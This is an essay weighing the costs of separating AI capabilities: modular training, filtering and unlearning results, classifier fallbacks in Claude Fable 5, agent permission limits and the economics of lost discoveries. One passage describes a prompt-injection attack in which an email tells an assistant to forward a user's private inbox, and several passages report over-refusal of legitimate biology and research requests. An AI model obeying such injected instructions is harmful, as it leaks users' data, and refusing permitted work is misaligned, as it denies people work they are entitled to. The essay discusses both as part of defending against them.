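# The cost of keeping AI capabilities separated, and whether the added safety is worth it

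## What it means to separate AI capabilities, and the argument that separation is insurance

Separating AI capabilities means keeping chosen abilities out of the same AI system, or out of the version of it that most people can reach. Several researchers have proposed this, and some companies already practise a form of it, because they worry that certain abilities are dangerous in the wrong hands or become dangerous in combination. For example, a program that has expert knowledge of viruses, plans for itself and can order laboratory supplies poses a different problem from three programs that each have one of these abilities. But separated systems may run less efficiently, and scientists who could have used a single, more capable system may make some discoveries later or not at all. Defenders usually compare these losses to an insurance premium, which society pays to guard against a catastrophe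 that may well never happen.

### Capabilities, general systems and specialised systems

A capability is the ability of an AI system to perform a particular type of task, such as translating a letter or finding a flaw in a computer program. Many capabilities are dual-use, meaning that they can be used for both good and harm. The usual example is knowledge of virology, which can help a researcher create a vaccine or a criminal design a deadly pathogen, as described in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A developer whose only model has such a capability must either release it and accept some misuse, or withhold it and lose the benefits. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) calls this the dual-use dilemma, and separating capabilities is an attempt to escape it.

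The word "general" is harder to define. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) define a system's generality, a little loosely, as the number of tasks that outside users can ask it to perform, so a specialised system offers only a few, preferably with a clear specification. They also consider counting a system's uses, but find that the count depends on how one describes them. For example, a language model that translates posts on a social network could be doing social media, translation or next-word prediction. Another option is to define generality by revenue, as OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly did in private, but they observe that this would make BlackRock's investment software more general than a language model.

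A specialised system can still be huge under this definition. A program that only recommends videos may contain trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. So a system that offers only a few tasks may still have other abilities, and an attacker who gets around its restrictions may find them.

### Three levels of separation

Developers can divide capabilities between systems, between versions of one model, or between the permissions they give an agent (an AI system that takes actions for a user).

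K. Eric Drexler uses translation to illustrate a much broader proposal for dividing AI capabilities among separate systems. A translation system takes in text, returns text, and is then finished. The proposal took shape in two reports for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The earlier one, *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015), starts from an AI system that is already good at improving other AI systems. Developers ask it to build the most compact system that can still learn. Vocabulary, facts and plans for acting in the world contribute little to learning itself, so they are left out to keep the system compact. Drexler compares the result to an infant, who can learn any language before knowing one. The developers then teach each copy of this learner a single field and record everything they feed it. One copy might become a theorem prover and another an aircraft engineer with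 no knowledge of politics. After a job, they can restore the copy to an earlier saved state so that it does not accumulate information. Finally, they link the specialists together and add another to communicate with people.

Drexler admits that it may be very hard to judge what a system could infer from the knowledge it is given. His later report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), largely avoids this difficulty by limiting the system's task instead of its knowledge. A translation system may know a great deal of history, psychology and chemistry, provided that it applies all of this to translating. Broad ability then comes from a large collection of bounded services. Some coordinate others, and some develop new services when people want them. The collection could do what a single general agent could do, without any component that pursues open-ended goals of its own.

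Drexler says this arrangement sacrifices neither efficiency nor generality. If he is right, separation would sacrifice almost nothing, and there is little left to argue about. But developers have mostly done the opposite so far. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from single-objective systems to generalist models that serve as the base for many applications. Drexler also warned in 2015 that safe components can form a risky system, and *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) has since proved in a formal model that this can happen.

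Capabilities can also be separated between versions of a model. A biosecurity laboratory might get a version that can discuss advanced virology, while the version a teenager uses for homework lacks that ability. The set of capabilities a version has is its capability profile. Ideally, a developer would train a separate model for each profile. With four dual-use subjects, each present or absent, that could mean training sixteen models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes the cost as prohibitive for the largest systems. Modular training aims to avoid this cost by producing many profiles from one training run.

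For now, companies mostly restrict access to a capability that remains in the model. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for general use, sends certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offered it at first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic expected the safeguards to catch some legitimate scientific and security work too, and each such false alarm is a small part of the insurance premium. When it later added a new classifier, a program that screens for suspicious requests, the company conceded that harmless coding and debugging tasks would trigger it more often.

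Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish removing a capability, so that nobody can draw it out, from suppressing it, so that the model still has it but normally declines to use it. Suppression is the weaker safeguard, and many existing methods achieve only that. Even unlearning, further training intended to erase a subject, can leave traces from which the knowledge re-emerges.

Separating capabilities at the level of permissions doesn't require removing any ability from the model. For example, an email assistant might read a person's new messages, search old ones and send replies. An attacker can email it an instruction to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them, and the assistant may obey. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and nobody has a reliable defence against it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore recommends that an agent have at most two of three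 powers within one session: processing untrusted material, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. The email assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or wait for its owner to approve each draft to a new recipient. Any of these restrictions would block the attack, even if the assistant didn't recognise it.

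Meta acknowledges that each option also makes the assistant worse at its job. If a task needs all three powers at once, the company wants the assistant to be supervised by a human or checked in some other reliable way. These safeguards can fail too, for instance when a user clicks through a warning without reading it.

### Aguirre's three-property test

These levels describe where a developer might separate capabilities. They leave open which combinations are worth keeping apart. The best-known answer for the most powerful systems comes from Anthony Aguirre, who is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the most acute risks arise where high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence meet in one system. An appendix gives working definitions:

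| Property | A system has it strongly if it | Examples | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | performs many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or can easily be made to | self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | has a wide scope, handles tasks for which nobody specifically trained it, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars |
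| Intelligence | matches human experts at its best tasks (for a general system, across a broad range of tasks) | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong in only one of the three properties. It outdoes human experts, but it does one kind of thing and does not act on its own. Aguirre would impose no requirements on training such a system. If a system were strong in two properties, its developer would have to register with a national authority and, before deployment, submit independent audits and a safety case (a reasoned demonstration that the risk of major harm stays below a set level). If it were strong in all three, the authority would have to approve a safety and security plan before training began. The developer would also be liable for any harm the system did, even if nobody had been careless, while a system that is weak, narrow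 or passive could qualify for the ordinary, fault-based rules. These rules would give companies a reason to leave one property out.

The difficulty lies in the words "can easily be made to". A programmer can take a language model that only answers questions, connect it to tools and let it run on its own. Such agents have become common since Aguirre wrote in March 2025. A general model with expert-level skills may therefore meet all three conditions on the day of its release, whatever its developer intended.

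### Pauses, bans and good goals

Separation is easy to confuse with a pause or a ban, partly because the same people often support more than one of these proposals. A pause halts the training of new systems for a time. In one version Aguirre sketches, the US government asks companies to stop any training run above 10^27 arithmetic operations while it opens talks with other countries. A ban has no end date, and Aguirre would also prohibit models above that threshold until an international agreement lifted the cap. Separation lets training continue and the capability exist somewhere, but restricts which other capabilities it is combined with and who can use it. Someone can accept the three-property test and reject the cap on computation, or the other way round.

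Siddiqui and colleagues defend something closer to a ban on individual capabilities. They would deny everyone detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal, whatever the context. A supporter of separation might instead give a vetted laboratory some of the capabilities that the public version lacks.

Their paper is more useful for contrasting capability control with alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and values. An aligned system has to judge context, since a request that is fine in a classroom may be illegal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control sets hard limits meant to hold even under attack. The two also have separate downsides, although both usually arise during the same stage of training. Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that capability control causes most of the performance loss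 that people blame on alignment, and cite models that refuse harmless requests as support. If they are right, users already give up some performance for the protection of capability control, but attribute the loss to alignment.

### The argument in five premises

Aguirre gives a compact version of the insurance argument in *Engineering the future*, the online edition of one chapter of the essay Keep The Future Human. Aguirre grants that cures for disease would take longer without fully general AI and calls this "a real cost", but argues that "we may lose surprisingly little" because human experts with narrower tools could supply most of the benefits. If humanity waits, almost everyone can still enjoy the remaining benefits later, whereas some disasters can't be undone. Aguirre's target is superhuman general AI, which is much more than most separation schemes would restrict, but the same reasoning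 applies to them. The argument needs five premises.

1. Separation costs efficiency and some innovation, but a bearable amount.
2. Separation lowers the probability of catastrophe.
3. The reduction is worth more than the premium, and more than the same sum would achieve if society spent it on other safeguards.
4. This holds even if the probability of catastrophe is small or unknown.
5. The benefits given up do not outweigh the protection.

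A complete premium would already include every benefit given up, but Premise 5 is worth stating separately because some of those benefits are lives. Aguirre's "almost everyone" leaves out the people who die while the rest wait. How much their deaths should count against a small chance of losing everyone is a moral question as well as an economic one.

### The basic inequality

The comparison at the centre of the argument is short. Let Δp be the risk reduction, meaning the fall in the probability of catastrophe that separation brings. Let V be the value of what the catastrophe would destroy, and C the premium. Separation is worth buying only if

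Δp × V > C.

Dividing the premium by the value at stake gives the break-even risk reduction, C/V, the smallest reduction at which the purchase makes sense.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would destroy $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, and that separation costs $200 billion. Separation then breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. If it lowers the probability from 1% to 0.7%, the reduction is worth $300 billion, which is more than separation costs. Separation would still be the wrong choice if another safeguard could cut the probability by 0.4 points for the same money, which is the reason for the second half of premise 3. It would also fail the test if including the cost of delayed medicines raised the total to $400 billion. And if the probability were only 0.1% without separation, eliminating the risk entirely would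 be worth only $100 billion, less than separation costs.

The economist Charles Jones has built a much fuller model of this kind of trade-off, but even the simple version shows that the answer depends heavily on V. If the catastrophe were human extinction and V were a hundred times larger, the break-even reduction would drop to 0.002 percentage points, or one chance in 50,000, which is far too small to measure.

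## What separation costs in computation and performance

The $200 billion premium in that example was invented. Researchers have measured parts of the real premium, namely the extra computation that separated systems need and the tasks that people do less well with them. According to premise 1, both are bearable.

### Why learning together can beat learning apart

A developer who wants a translator, a chemist and a programmer could train three models on three separate collections of text. A result in statistics suggests this would be wasteful. In 1956 Charles Stein proved that pooling measurements can improve estimates of three or more quantities, even if the quantities have nothing to do with each other. When the measurement errors are bell-shaped, some pooling method has a smaller total error on average than estimating each quantity by itself, whatever the true values are.

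Suppose there are ten quantities, and each measurement has a variance of 1, so that the square of its error averages 1. Taking the ten measurements at face value gives a total expected squared error of 10. The James-Stein estimator, which Stein later published with Willard James, shrinks all ten towards a point chosen in advance, such as zero:

estimate = (1 − 8/S) × measurement

Here S is the sum of the ten squared measurements, and 8 is the number of quantities minus two. The formula barely changes the measurements when they lie far from zero, because S is then large, but it pulls them strongly toward zero when they lie close to it. When all ten true values are exactly zero, the total expected error falls from 10 to 2. When each true value is one unit away from zero, the total is about 6.2, and at three units it is about 9.3. As the true values move further from zero, the total approaches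 10 but never reaches it, so pooling always reduces the expected error, though eventually by very little.

The total error falls, but the error for one of the ten may rise. Suppose that nine true values are zero and the tenth is 3. The total expected error still falls, from 10 to about 6. The expected error for each of the nine drops from 1 to 0.35, but the error for the tenth rises from 1 to about 2.8, because the others pull its estimate towards zero. A model trained on everything could likewise do better on average but worse at the one subject that resembles nothing else.

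El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who favour specialised systems, call this argument "very compelling". They connect it with scaling laws, the observation that models improve as developers train them on more data of every sort. But they reply that Stein's result concerns only information, and that a pooled estimator may need significantly more computational resources than the separate ones. They add that scientists could in principle learn from every field at once, but have organised themselves into specialised communities.

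They also point out that the result is based on the assumption that the data is safe to learn from. A video site that learns from all its users together makes better recommendations than one that learns from each user separately, but it also lets fake accounts influence what everyone else sees. More varied training data also makes malicious or private items harder to spot.

The point about computation matters less for a company than for a scientist, because a developer can buy more chips, while a person can't study every field. The shift to generalist models suggests that most developers have found this worthwhile. Poisoned data is a more lasting worry, but it is a reason to think general systems are riskier, and it doesn't make separate ones cheaper to train.

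Stein's result concerns how a system learns, so a developer could get around it by letting a model learn from everything and removing a subject afterwards.

### One training run with removable parts

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* tests one such method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), developed at AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere. Each of a language model's many layers contains a large block of parameters that stores much of the model's knowledge. GRAM keeps this block, called the core, and adds a small module beside it for each dual-use subject.

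During training, text arrives in batches labelled by subject. A batch of virology papers passes through both the core and the virology module. Training always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so most of the virology knowledge ends up in the module. When a batch of ordinary text arrives, training adjusts the core, and one time in five it also switches on a randomly chosen module. This trains the core to work with or without the modules. To remove virology from the finished model, the developer switches off its module.

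The researchers wanted to know how much performance this costs compared with an ordinary model, trained on all the same subjects with the same amount of computation. Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, and their loss measures how badly they predict. The compute ratio turns a difference in loss into a difference in training:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to reach this loss / the ordinary model's full training

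A ratio of 0.94 on a subject means that the model does as well on it as an ordinary model stopped after 94% of its training. The ratio should be 1 or higher for subjects that a version is supposed to keep, and as low as possible for removed subjects. In practice it cannot reach zero, because much of predicting a virology paper is predicting English.

The first experiment used two million short children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters, stood in for dangerous knowledge. The last column of the table gives the result after someone tries to restore a removed topic by training the model further on a small sample of it.

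| Method | Other 44 topics | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate models trained on filtered text | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Small add-ons trained afterwards (LoRA) | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matches separate models trained on data that excluded the removed topics. Unlearning appears to require little computation, but nearly all of the removed knowledge returns when someone retrains the model.

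Using the same stories, the researchers varied how often a batch on a dual-use topic could adjust the core, from never to always. Across that range, the ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on the ordinary topics and from 0.88 to 1.04 on the kept topics. It also rose on the removed topics, from 0.69 to 0.89 before retraining and from 0.78 to 0.97 after. A developer therefore has to trade the model's performance against how cleanly a topic can be removed.

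The second experiment was more realistic. The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, computer code and scientific papers. They added 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They compared five capability profiles, one with none of the four subjects and four with a single subject each. GRAM produced all five profiles from one training run that used no more computation than training an ordinary model, a fifth of what filtering needed to train a separate model for each profile. GRAM did nearly as well as the ordinary model on general text, and about as well as filtering at keeping and removing knowledge of the four subjects.

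Virology performance stayed the same when all four modules were on, even though training had never switched them all on together. If this holds for other combinations, one run can supply all sixteen profiles that four subjects allow, which would save more computation. LoRA add-ons did about as well as GRAM on single subjects in this experiment, but they got worse when the researchers combined them.

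The fivefold figure compares two ways of separating capabilities, but premise 1 requires a comparison with not separating them at all. In that comparison, total compute is equal by design, because the researchers shortened GRAM's training to offset the compute used by the modules, so the loss is in performance. If a training run costs $1 billion (an invented figure), a compute ratio of 0.94 on general text means that the developer gets a model that ordinary training could produce for $940 million, a loss of $60 million. The four modules also take up memory, since each adds a tenth to the size of the blocks beside it. Many developers would have to pay these expenses many times over before the total came near $200 billion, so if separation is expensive, most of the expense must come from something else.

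The researchers repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. On general text and virology, which they kept, the filtered models stayed close to the ordinary ones at every size. On the removed subjects, the filtered models fell further behind as they grew, and they became harder to retrain. GRAM followed the same pattern. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn how language works, which any text can teach, while large models also learn facts found only in virology papers. These results favor separation, because protection increased with model size without a greater loss of performance on the kept material. But the researchers trained only one model of each type at the two largest sizes, and GRAM's virology result at 5 billion parameters was oddly high, which they attribute to a setting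 they hadn't adjusted.

Five billion parameters is small compared with the leading commercial models, and nobody has shown that the trend continues to their size. The researchers don't know whether the separation survives the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave well. They also warn that companies may not want the added complexity. All the results are for loss, which predicts usefulness fairly well but doesn't measure it directly.

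The most serious limit of every method is that some harmful and useful capabilities overlap so much that it may be impossible to separate them cleanly. For example, making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against. Removing a module that held everything about growing pathogens would also remove some of the knowledge needed for vaccine research.

### The cost of imperfect labels

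All of this depends on the developer knowing which text belongs to which subject. Nobody can check billions of documents by hand, so developers rely on automatic classifiers that need little computation but can miss dangerous text or discard harmless text.

The GRAM researchers tested the first kind of error by hiding half of the labels from a model with 400 million parameters. Filtering has to treat unlabelled text as ordinary, so the filtered model still learned the forbidden subjects, reaching a compute ratio of 0.85 on them, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. GRAM left every module on for unlabelled text and let training adjust everything. The researchers' unconfirmed explanation is that a module that has begun to specialise in virology also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. The trade-off was that GRAM had a slightly lower ratio on general text, 0.96 against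 0.99.

A third model in this test had perfect labels, so it saw none of the forbidden text. Its ratio on general text was lower still, at 0.92, probably because training on virology and nuclear physics papers also improves a model on other subjects. Stein's result would lead one to expect this kind of gain from pooling. The loss from filtering varied between experiments, though, from about 8% of effective training here to 4% on the children's stories and only 1% in the experiment with 800 million parameters.

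Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, had earlier tried a stricter method related to GRAM. They reserved part of a model for one subject and never let text labeled as being on that subject adjust the rest. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general knowledge, their method removed more biology than either filter. But it needed about 6% more computation to reach that level, a penalty similar to GRAM's on the children's stories.

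The removal was also durable. To bring biology back to its normal level, Shilov and colleagues had to retrain the model on 92 million tokens of biology, the same number as for the stricter filter. A model that had unlearned the subject needed 13 million. In a separate test, they tried to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model, and hid some of the Spanish stories among the unlabelled text. Filtering failed quickly once even a few slipped through, while their method became less effective only gradually. Their method was also somewhat worse than filtering at English, so here too the more robust removal weakened an ability the model was meant to keep.

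Filters can also remove a lot of harmless text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered hazardous biology out of a model's training data. Their classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but as Shilov and colleagues note, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and the filter removed over 8% of the training data. If that precision held throughout, more than 4% of all the text was harmless material removed by mistake. O'Brien and colleagues still observed no decline in unrelated capabilities. A model can apparently miss a good deal of text without much harm to its general performance, and any losses are likely to be in subjects close to the filtered one.

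Across these experiments, the loss from removing a few subjects ranged from nothing measurable to about a tenth of a model's effective training. The results support premise 1 for small models, and only for subjects that developers can separate from the rest.

### What users lose

As long as companies mostly screen requests, the cost of separation falls on the people whose requests don't get through.

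When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that less than 5% of sessions had reduced performance. In the rest, users got essentially the same performance as from the restricted Claude Mythos 5. The false alarms were partly deliberate. Anthropic later explained that it had allowed a much larger safety margin than at any earlier launch. For biology and chemistry, it went further and sent most requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

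An average over all sessions is a poor guide to what biologists experience, since most users presumably never ask about viruses. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that results varied widely across outside tests. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that the model handed over about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, it handed over about 35%. Another company, Vals AI, reported that the model refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity.

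Vals AI also scored Fable 5 in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions it refused and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Fable 5's score on the company's overall index was only slightly lower with refusals counted as failures, at 74.92% instead of 75.14%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

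Which score better reflects what a user loses depends on how they access the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker model takes over automatically, and it does nearly as well on exam questions. A programmer who connects to Fable directly gets no answer in those cases unless they have set up a replacement. The weaker model seems to be a poorer substitute on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over, although the two groups of tasks may not have been equally hard.

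Anthropic has since reduced false alarms considerably. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, chiefly by letting through questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Some users could also expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.1 produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology.

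These percentages have different baselines, so multiplying them would not give a new share of sessions. But they show that much of the original performance loss came from crude classifiers rather than from separation itself. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's. If so, users regained a lot of performance in five months without losing any protection.

Professional biologists have gained much less. Anthropic's current help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, still lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design among the subjects that often trigger a switch, and advises against using Fable for professional biology research. This is again because useful and harmful work can look alike. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating the components of snake venom that make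 blood pressure crash. From the request alone, a classifier can't easily distinguish such a project from an attempt to make a poison.

The help page also describes some smaller drawbacks. The classifiers check files and search results as well as the user's own words, so a scientist can trigger them by uploading a paper. After a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back. To make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive, Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. These include requests blocked by its biology classifier, so a virologist can be charged for a refusal.

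When Anthropic released Fable 5, it also covertly limited the model's use for AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers, developers and policy experts objected within hours, and that the company withdrew the policy. Fable models still hand over a narrow set of requests about building advanced AI, but they now notify the user. A hidden restriction is worse for researchers than an open one of the same size, because a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the idea was bad or the model was restricted.

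Vetted users can avoid most of these losses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for access to Mythos, and they have a good deal to gain from it. A Mozilla engineer told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 scored roughly twice as high as Mythos 5.1 on vulnerability discovery metrics in scans of the Firefox browser. Pogorelec notes that business customers outside the programme can also use Mythos to scan their own code through a separate product. The loss is therefore greatest for legitimate researchers who don't belong to an approved organisation or are still waiting for approval.

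How large these losses seem also depends on the alternative. With the safeguards, users lose a great deal in biology compared with an unrestricted release. But Anthropic says that it would otherwise have held the whole model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers. Compared with that delay, separation gave programmers, lawyers and everyone else the model sooner, and biologists lost little that they would have had in the meantime. Whether someone sees the policy as a loss or a gain therefore depends on whether they think an unrestricted release would have been safe.

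### What agents lose with their permissions

Restricting permissions has drawbacks too, as Meta acknowledged when it recommended that an agent hold at most two of three risky powers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues go further. They apply the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs, and conclude that a running AI model should typically have no access to the internet, files or a keyboard. This would limit the harm a flaw could do. But an agent without any of this access can't book a flight or fix a program, so the rule would prevent most of what people use agents for.

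CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), keeps more of the usefulness. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps to take. A second model reads untrusted material, such as incoming emails, and extracts details like a date or an address, but it can't use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks any action that breaks the rules set for it.

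On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks involving email, banking, travel and office work, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. Users therefore lose about one in twelve of the tasks that the unprotected agent could complete. CaMeL also typically used a little under three times as many tokens, and companies charge by the token. Some of the lost tasks are hard to recover under any design of this kind. For example, if someone asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email says, the system can't write the plan before reading the email.

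Tokens become cheaper as models improve, so using three times as many may soon matter little for most tasks. But a task that the agent can't do will still be a loss, though the user can often do it by hand or approve the doubtful step.

### Specialised and general models on the same task

Some separation schemes would replace general models with specialists. How much performance this loses depends on how specialists compare with general models, which have improved quickly. Anthropic tested several models on a step in designing gene therapies, predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The test used unpublished data from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which had not been trained specifically for this task, did better than sophisticated models dedicated to proteins.

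This result comes from a single task, chosen and run by the company that sells the general model, and shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict. But it goes against the old expectation that a specialized system will beat a general one. Scarce data may be part of the explanation. Pooling should help most when there are few measurements, as there are for any particular virus, because a model also trained on the rest of biology can fill some of the gaps.

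General models have practical advantages too. People who split a job between several systems must decide which one does what and pass results between them. They also need to know beforehand which specialist models they will want, while a general model can take on a task nobody foresaw.

Specialised programs and models remain valuable as tools. In Anthropic's drug-design work, Mythos 5 chose where on a protein a drug should attach, selected and ran specialised design programs, and recovered when they failed. It matched or beat skilled human operators. In another project, it worked largely on its own for more than a week to build a specialised model that recognises cells with the same role in different animals. That model outperformed a recent one published in *Science* and was a hundred times smaller.

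The last example partly supports Drexler's expectation that AI services would develop new services on demand. A small specialist can perform better than a large model and use less computation, provided that a more general model exists to build it. So society might give most people the specialists and let only a few trusted laboratories use the general model that makes them. This arrangement could have few drawbacks for tasks that someone has already anticipated. Other tasks would have to wait until a laboratory built specialists for them, which could slow discovery.

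### When only a few tasks bear the cost

The measured effects of separation range from a few percent of training compute to failure on nearly every biology question, so they are hard to summarize in one figure. The total burden also depends heavily on how many tasks need the safeguards. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, an essay posted on AI safety and effective altruism forums, argues that even very burdensome safeguards can be practical if developers reserve them for the small share of tasks that could lead to catastrophe.

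The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that an ordinary task costs 1 unit, and that a share f of all tasks costs k times as much because of separation. The average cost is then

(1 − f) × 1 + f × k = 1 + f × (k − 1)

If 1% of tasks need ten times as much computation, the average rises from 1 to 0.99 + 0.10 = 1.09, an increase of 9%. If one task in a thousand needs a hundred times as much, the increase is 9.9%. A company that would refuse to use ten times as much computation for every task might accept either of these increases, which matters if its competitors use no extra computation.

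The essay suggests two ways to find the critical tasks. Developers can learn to recognise them, since changing the database of a nuclear weapons programme obviously calls for more care than changing a hobbyist's. They can also organise work so that the dangerous part stays small, as companies do when they let only a few employees make payments from the main bank account.

The essay concedes that risk might be spread too widely across tasks for this to work, though its author does not expect that. A more ordinary problem is that the total cost depends on how many tasks the developer treats as dangerous, which may be far more than the number that are. If 1% of tasks are dangerous but a classifier has to flag five tasks for each of them, then 5% of tasks cost ten times as much, and the total rises by 45% instead of 9%. Better classifiers therefore reduce the extra cost. Screening also costs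 something, and every task has to go through it.

The average also doesn't show how unevenly the expensive 1% of requests is spread among users. Some people work on dangerous subjects full time. A virologist whose every request falls within the 1% would pay ten times as much for all of them, while a programmer who never works on security might notice nothing. If the 1% were spread evenly, each person would occasionally wait longer or pay more.

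## What separation costs in discoveries and new ideas

The costs so far have been visible as extra computation, a lower test score or a refusal that frustrated a biologist. Premise 1 also covers innovation, where losses are much harder to see.

### Dearer results and missing ones

A loss of efficiency means paying more for the same result, while a loss of innovation means getting a result late or never. If a laboratory spends $2 million using two specialised models to find a drug that one general model would have found for $1 million, it has lost $1 million and can see the loss in its accounts. But if one model has learned about a drug's side effect, the other has learned about a disease that this side effect would treat, and nobody puts the two facts together, the laboratory misses a treatment without knowing it.

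The cost also depends on whether a discovery comes late or never. If the treatment would be worth $100 million a year (an invented figure), finding it three years late costs about $300 million. Never finding it costs about $2 billion, or roughly seven times as much, with future benefits discounted at 5% a year.

Lower efficiency can reduce innovation. If separation doubles the price of an experiment and the budget stays the same, scientists run half as many experiments and miss some discoveries.

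Nobody can list the discoveries that didn't happen, so critics of separation can imagine any number of lost cures, and defenders can reply that nobody seems to be missing anything. To estimate the loss, economists need either a theory of where ideas come from or a case in which some inventions faced a barrier and similar ones did not.

### New ideas as combinations of old ones

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman models new ideas as combinations of old ones. He compares this to an agricultural research station, which breeds better plants by crossing the varieties it already has. Successful crosses can be used in further crosses, so knowledge builds on itself. Each attempt takes money and may fail. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* recounts Weitzman's example of Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of filament materials with the rest of his light-bulb design.

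Barriers between ideas reduce the number of possible combinations quickly. A stock of n ideas allows n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 ideas allow 4,950. If a barrier splits them into two groups of 50, and nobody can combine ideas across it, each group allows 1,225 pairs and the total falls to 2,450. Combinations of three ideas suffer more:

| Arrangement | Possible pairs | Possible triples |
|---|---|---|
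| 100 ideas together | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| Two sealed groups of 50 | 2,450 | 39,200 |
| Ten sealed groups of 10 | 450 | 1,200 |
| 100 ideas with four taken out | 4,560 | 142,880 |

Many important inventions needed more than two ingredients. *Recipes and Economic Growth* describes Gutenberg's printing press as a combination of movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. A specialist in writing materials might never have thought of the wine press.

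The last row of the table is closer to what AI companies do when they take a few subjects out of the public version. In this example, that removes about 8% of the pairs and 12% of the triples. Vetted users can still try the missing combinations, but they are a smaller group.

These counts overstate the loss, because most combinations are worthless. A children's chemistry set allows more mixtures than there are atoms in the universe, but hardly anyone would want them. In Weitzman's model, possible combinations multiply so fast that people soon have far more than they can investigate, and growth then depends on how quickly they can turn combinations into something usable.

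For example, suppose that a laboratory can test 200 pairs of ideas a year and that one pair in fifty is useful. It makes four discoveries a year with or without the barriers, until it runs out of pairs. It runs out after about 25 years if all 100 ideas can be paired with each other, 12 years if they are split into two equal groups, and a little over two years if they are split into ten. So moderate separation might not reduce discoveries for the first decade.

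This result assumes that pairs within a group are as promising as pairs across groups, and that testing stays slow. Pairs within a group may be less promising, since specialists have had decades to try the obvious combinations in their own field. Testing may also speed up. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) treats AI as a tool for searching through combinations. If AI let the laboratory test 5,000 pairs a year, it would test every pair within two groups of 50 in about six months. Separation therefore prevents more discoveries as AI gets better at research, and a small loss today is weak evidence of a small loss later.

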